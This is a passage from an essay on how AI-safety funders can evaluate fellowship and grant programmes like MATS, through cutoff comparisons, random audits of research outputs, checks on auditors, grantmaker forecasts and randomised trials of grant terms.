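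This method assumes that mentors can't separate the two people very well, and some evidence supports that. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared fellows' application data with the marks their mentors later gave them. The application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in marks, depending on the cohort. MATS concluded that it might be able to identify the weakest applicants, but that ranking people within the top fifth was largely guesswork. This helps evaluation, because it means that people on either side of the cutoff differ mostly by luck. The analysis covered only people who got in, though, and mentors may learn things that the application data miss, so an evaluator should check whether those who got offers already had more papers.

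Many applicants who narrowly miss a place at MATS will join another fellowship, so comparing them with those who narrowly got in measures what MATS adds over a person's next-best option. That is less than what it adds over no training at all. The comparison also gives little evidence about the strongest fellows, who were never near the cutoff. A funder who wants firmer evidence could ask MATS to fill its last 20 places by lottery from 40 applicants it can't rank against each other.

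Even with a good control group, jobs and papers are not the best outcomes to compare. In one survey, 32 alumni told MATS that they had gained research or technical skills from the program, and 30 said it had strengthened their résumé. A stronger résumé may only help a fellow get a job that would otherwise have gone to an equally good researcher, which doesn't benefit the field.

A funder who wants to know whether research is good will have to get someone to read it, because marks for research plans don't look like a good substitute. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compared reviewers' marks for fellows' research plans with ratings from the fellows' mentors. The correlation was 0.23 in one cohort, 0.11 in the next and 0.06 in the latest, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The marks had almost no relation to later publications either. Reviewers and mentors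 may value different things.

### Reading a random sample

Nobody can read everything carefully, but a funder can estimate how much of the work holds up by checking a random sample. Suppose a programme has produced 200 papers, posts and pieces of software. The funder draws 30 at random, asks readers whether each one's main claim holds up, and finds that 9 fail. The best estimate is that 30% of the programme's work fails. The 95% interval is roughly 17% to 48%, so probably between 34 and 96 of the 200 fail.

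The funder has to define failure before anyone starts reviewing the work. An experiment might fail because its code does not produce the reported result, or because a simpler explanation accounts for that result. An honest report that a method didn't work should pass. A conceptual argument should fail only if its conclusion does not follow from its assumptions, or if it ignores a published objection that defeats it.

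Because reviewers often disagree, two people should judge each output separately, with a third to settle any differences. If the first two spend four hours each at $150 an hour, reviewing each output costs $1,200, plus a little for the third reader. The table shows the benefit of a larger sample, assuming 30% of the outputs fail at every sample size.

| Outputs read | Failures | 95% interval | Cost |
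|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 11% to 60% | $12,000 |
| 30 | 9 | 17% to 48% | $36,000 |
| 60 | 18 | 20% to 43% | $72,000 |
| 100 | 30 | 22% to 40% | $120,000 |

Going from 30 to 100 outputs more than triples the cost and narrows the interval from 31 points to 18. These intervals ignore the size of the programme. If it produced only 200 outputs, reading 100 of them gives a narrower interval, roughly 24% to 36%. If the funder would ask for the same changes at 17% as at 48%, 30 outputs are enough.

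A sample this small can't reliably distinguish similar programmes. To tell a programme whose outputs fail 30% of the time from one whose outputs fail 20% of the time, the funder would have to read nearly 300 outputs from each, which is more than many programmes produce. Audits are good for finding serious problems and common kinds of mistakes, but a funder should not use them to rank programmes.

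### How to cheat an auditor

A programme can beat an audit by choosing what the auditor sees. If 60 of its 200 outputs are bad, it can easily offer 30 of the 140 good ones. If the funder draws the 30 at random instead, the chance that all of them are good is less than one in 100,000, so the programme's only safe plan is to produce fewer bad outputs.

Grantees can still influence the list from which the funder draws its sample. They might leave out their worst work, so the funder should compile the list itself from public sources and draw the sample only after the work is finished. They might also pad the list with trivial work. A programme that adds 100 trivial but correct notes to its 200 outputs cuts its failure rate from 30% to 20% without improving anything, so the audit rewards volume. To prevent this, the funder can make each output's chance of selection proportional to the staff time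 it took, so that 100 notes that took an hour each hardly affect the result.

Readers should also judge whether anyone should do something differently because of the work, since a grantee could pass every audit by making only small, safe claims. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* argues that even if every finding in psychology held up when repeated, the findings might not add up to cumulative knowledge.

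The auditors may be lenient or careless. Alignment researchers often know one another, and many will later apply to the same funder for grants. Hiding the authors' names helps a little, but a better safeguard is to slip in a few papers with errors the funder already knows about, along with some that specialists have checked thoroughly. If an auditor passes the flawed papers, the funder can give less weight to that auditor's other verdicts.

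These planted papers also help the funder correct its estimate of how much work is bad. Suppose readers miss 20% of bad outputs and wrongly fail 10% of good ones. If 5% of a programme's work is bad, they will report about 13.5%, nearly three times the true share. If 30% is bad, they will report 31%. An uncorrected estimate could therefore do the most harm to the best programmes.

If the 200 outputs cost $10 million, an audit of 30 costs less than 0.4% of that. Expert time is the tighter limit. The same audit takes 240 hours, so a funder that audited ten programmes a year would need more than one full-time expert. It could instead audit one programme in five, chosen at random, so that all of them have a reason to be careful. For small grants to individuals, it can draw 30 outputs from everything it funded that year. That sample will show how well its grants are doing overall, but not much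 about any one grantee.

AI can help with the first pass. The organisers of the Alignment Journal mention a specialised service that reviews a paper in about half an hour for $30 to $50, so reviewing all 200 outputs would cost at most $10,000. A human reader could then check anything the service flags, plus a random sample of the rest to find out what the AI misses. Grantees will run the same service before they publish and fix the errors it finds. That will improve the work, but the funder will no longer learn much from a clean report.

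If one failed output could end a grant, audits would push researchers towards low-risk questions, as short grants can. It is better to show the researchers the readers' comments, let them reply, and repeat the audit a year or two later. Audits used this way also avoid the very large penalties that a funder paying per paper would need to make careful work worthwhile.

### Checking the funder's own judgement

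When grants go wrong, the funder may be at fault rather than the researchers. To find out, the funder needs a record of what it expected when it made the grants, because people easily convince themselves afterwards that they saw a failure coming.

Each grantmaker could write down a few forecasts with every grant, such as a 70% chance that someone outside the team will be using the software in two years. If a grantmaker gave 20 grants a 70% forecast each and only 10 of those forecasts came true, the grantmaker is probably too optimistic, because accurate 70% forecasts would do that badly only about 5% of the time.

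Grantmakers should forecast outcomes worth having, because a forecast is also a target. If they predict that a team will publish two papers, they will look better when it does, and they may start pushing for the papers. They could instead predict whether two independent readers will think the main claim holds up, or whether the funder would make the same grant again.

The funder should also follow some of the people it turned down. Many will find money elsewhere, and their later work shows what the funder missed. A fund that scored its applications, as the Long-Term Future Fund did, could check whether the highest-scoring projects turned out better than those that barely passed, and whether those did better than the ones that narrowly missed. If the scores predicted nothing, the fund could stop spending time on fine distinctions. MATS similarly tested its application data against mentors'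 ratings.

Publishing disappointments is uncomfortable, and few organisations have much reason to do it. MATS has been fairly open about its own, asking alumni whether the programme had harmed their careers and publishing the complaints. One person said it had slowed their involvement in AI safety, and another said that writing a proposal and preparing a talk had taken a lot of time away from research. A funder could publish a short list each year of grants it would not make again, with the reasons but without the grantees' names. Applicants would learn what the funder cares about, and other funders could avoid the same mistakes.

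Forecasts and audits show how grants turned out but not whether different terms would have worked better. The Howard Hughes comparison could not separate the effects of money, time and freedom, but a funder could test one at a time. After choosing 80 grantees, it could randomly assign half to one-year renewable grants and half to three-year grants at the same annual rate. Nobody would lose a grant because of the experiment. After four years, reviewers who don't know each grantee's terms would judge the work.

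With 40 people in each group, such an experiment could reliably detect only a large difference in the share of work that fails, about 29 percentage points. With 160 in each group, it could detect a difference of about 14 points. Few alignment funders make that many similar grants in a year, but several could run the same experiment and pool the results if they agreed beforehand on the terms, the readers and the definition of failure.
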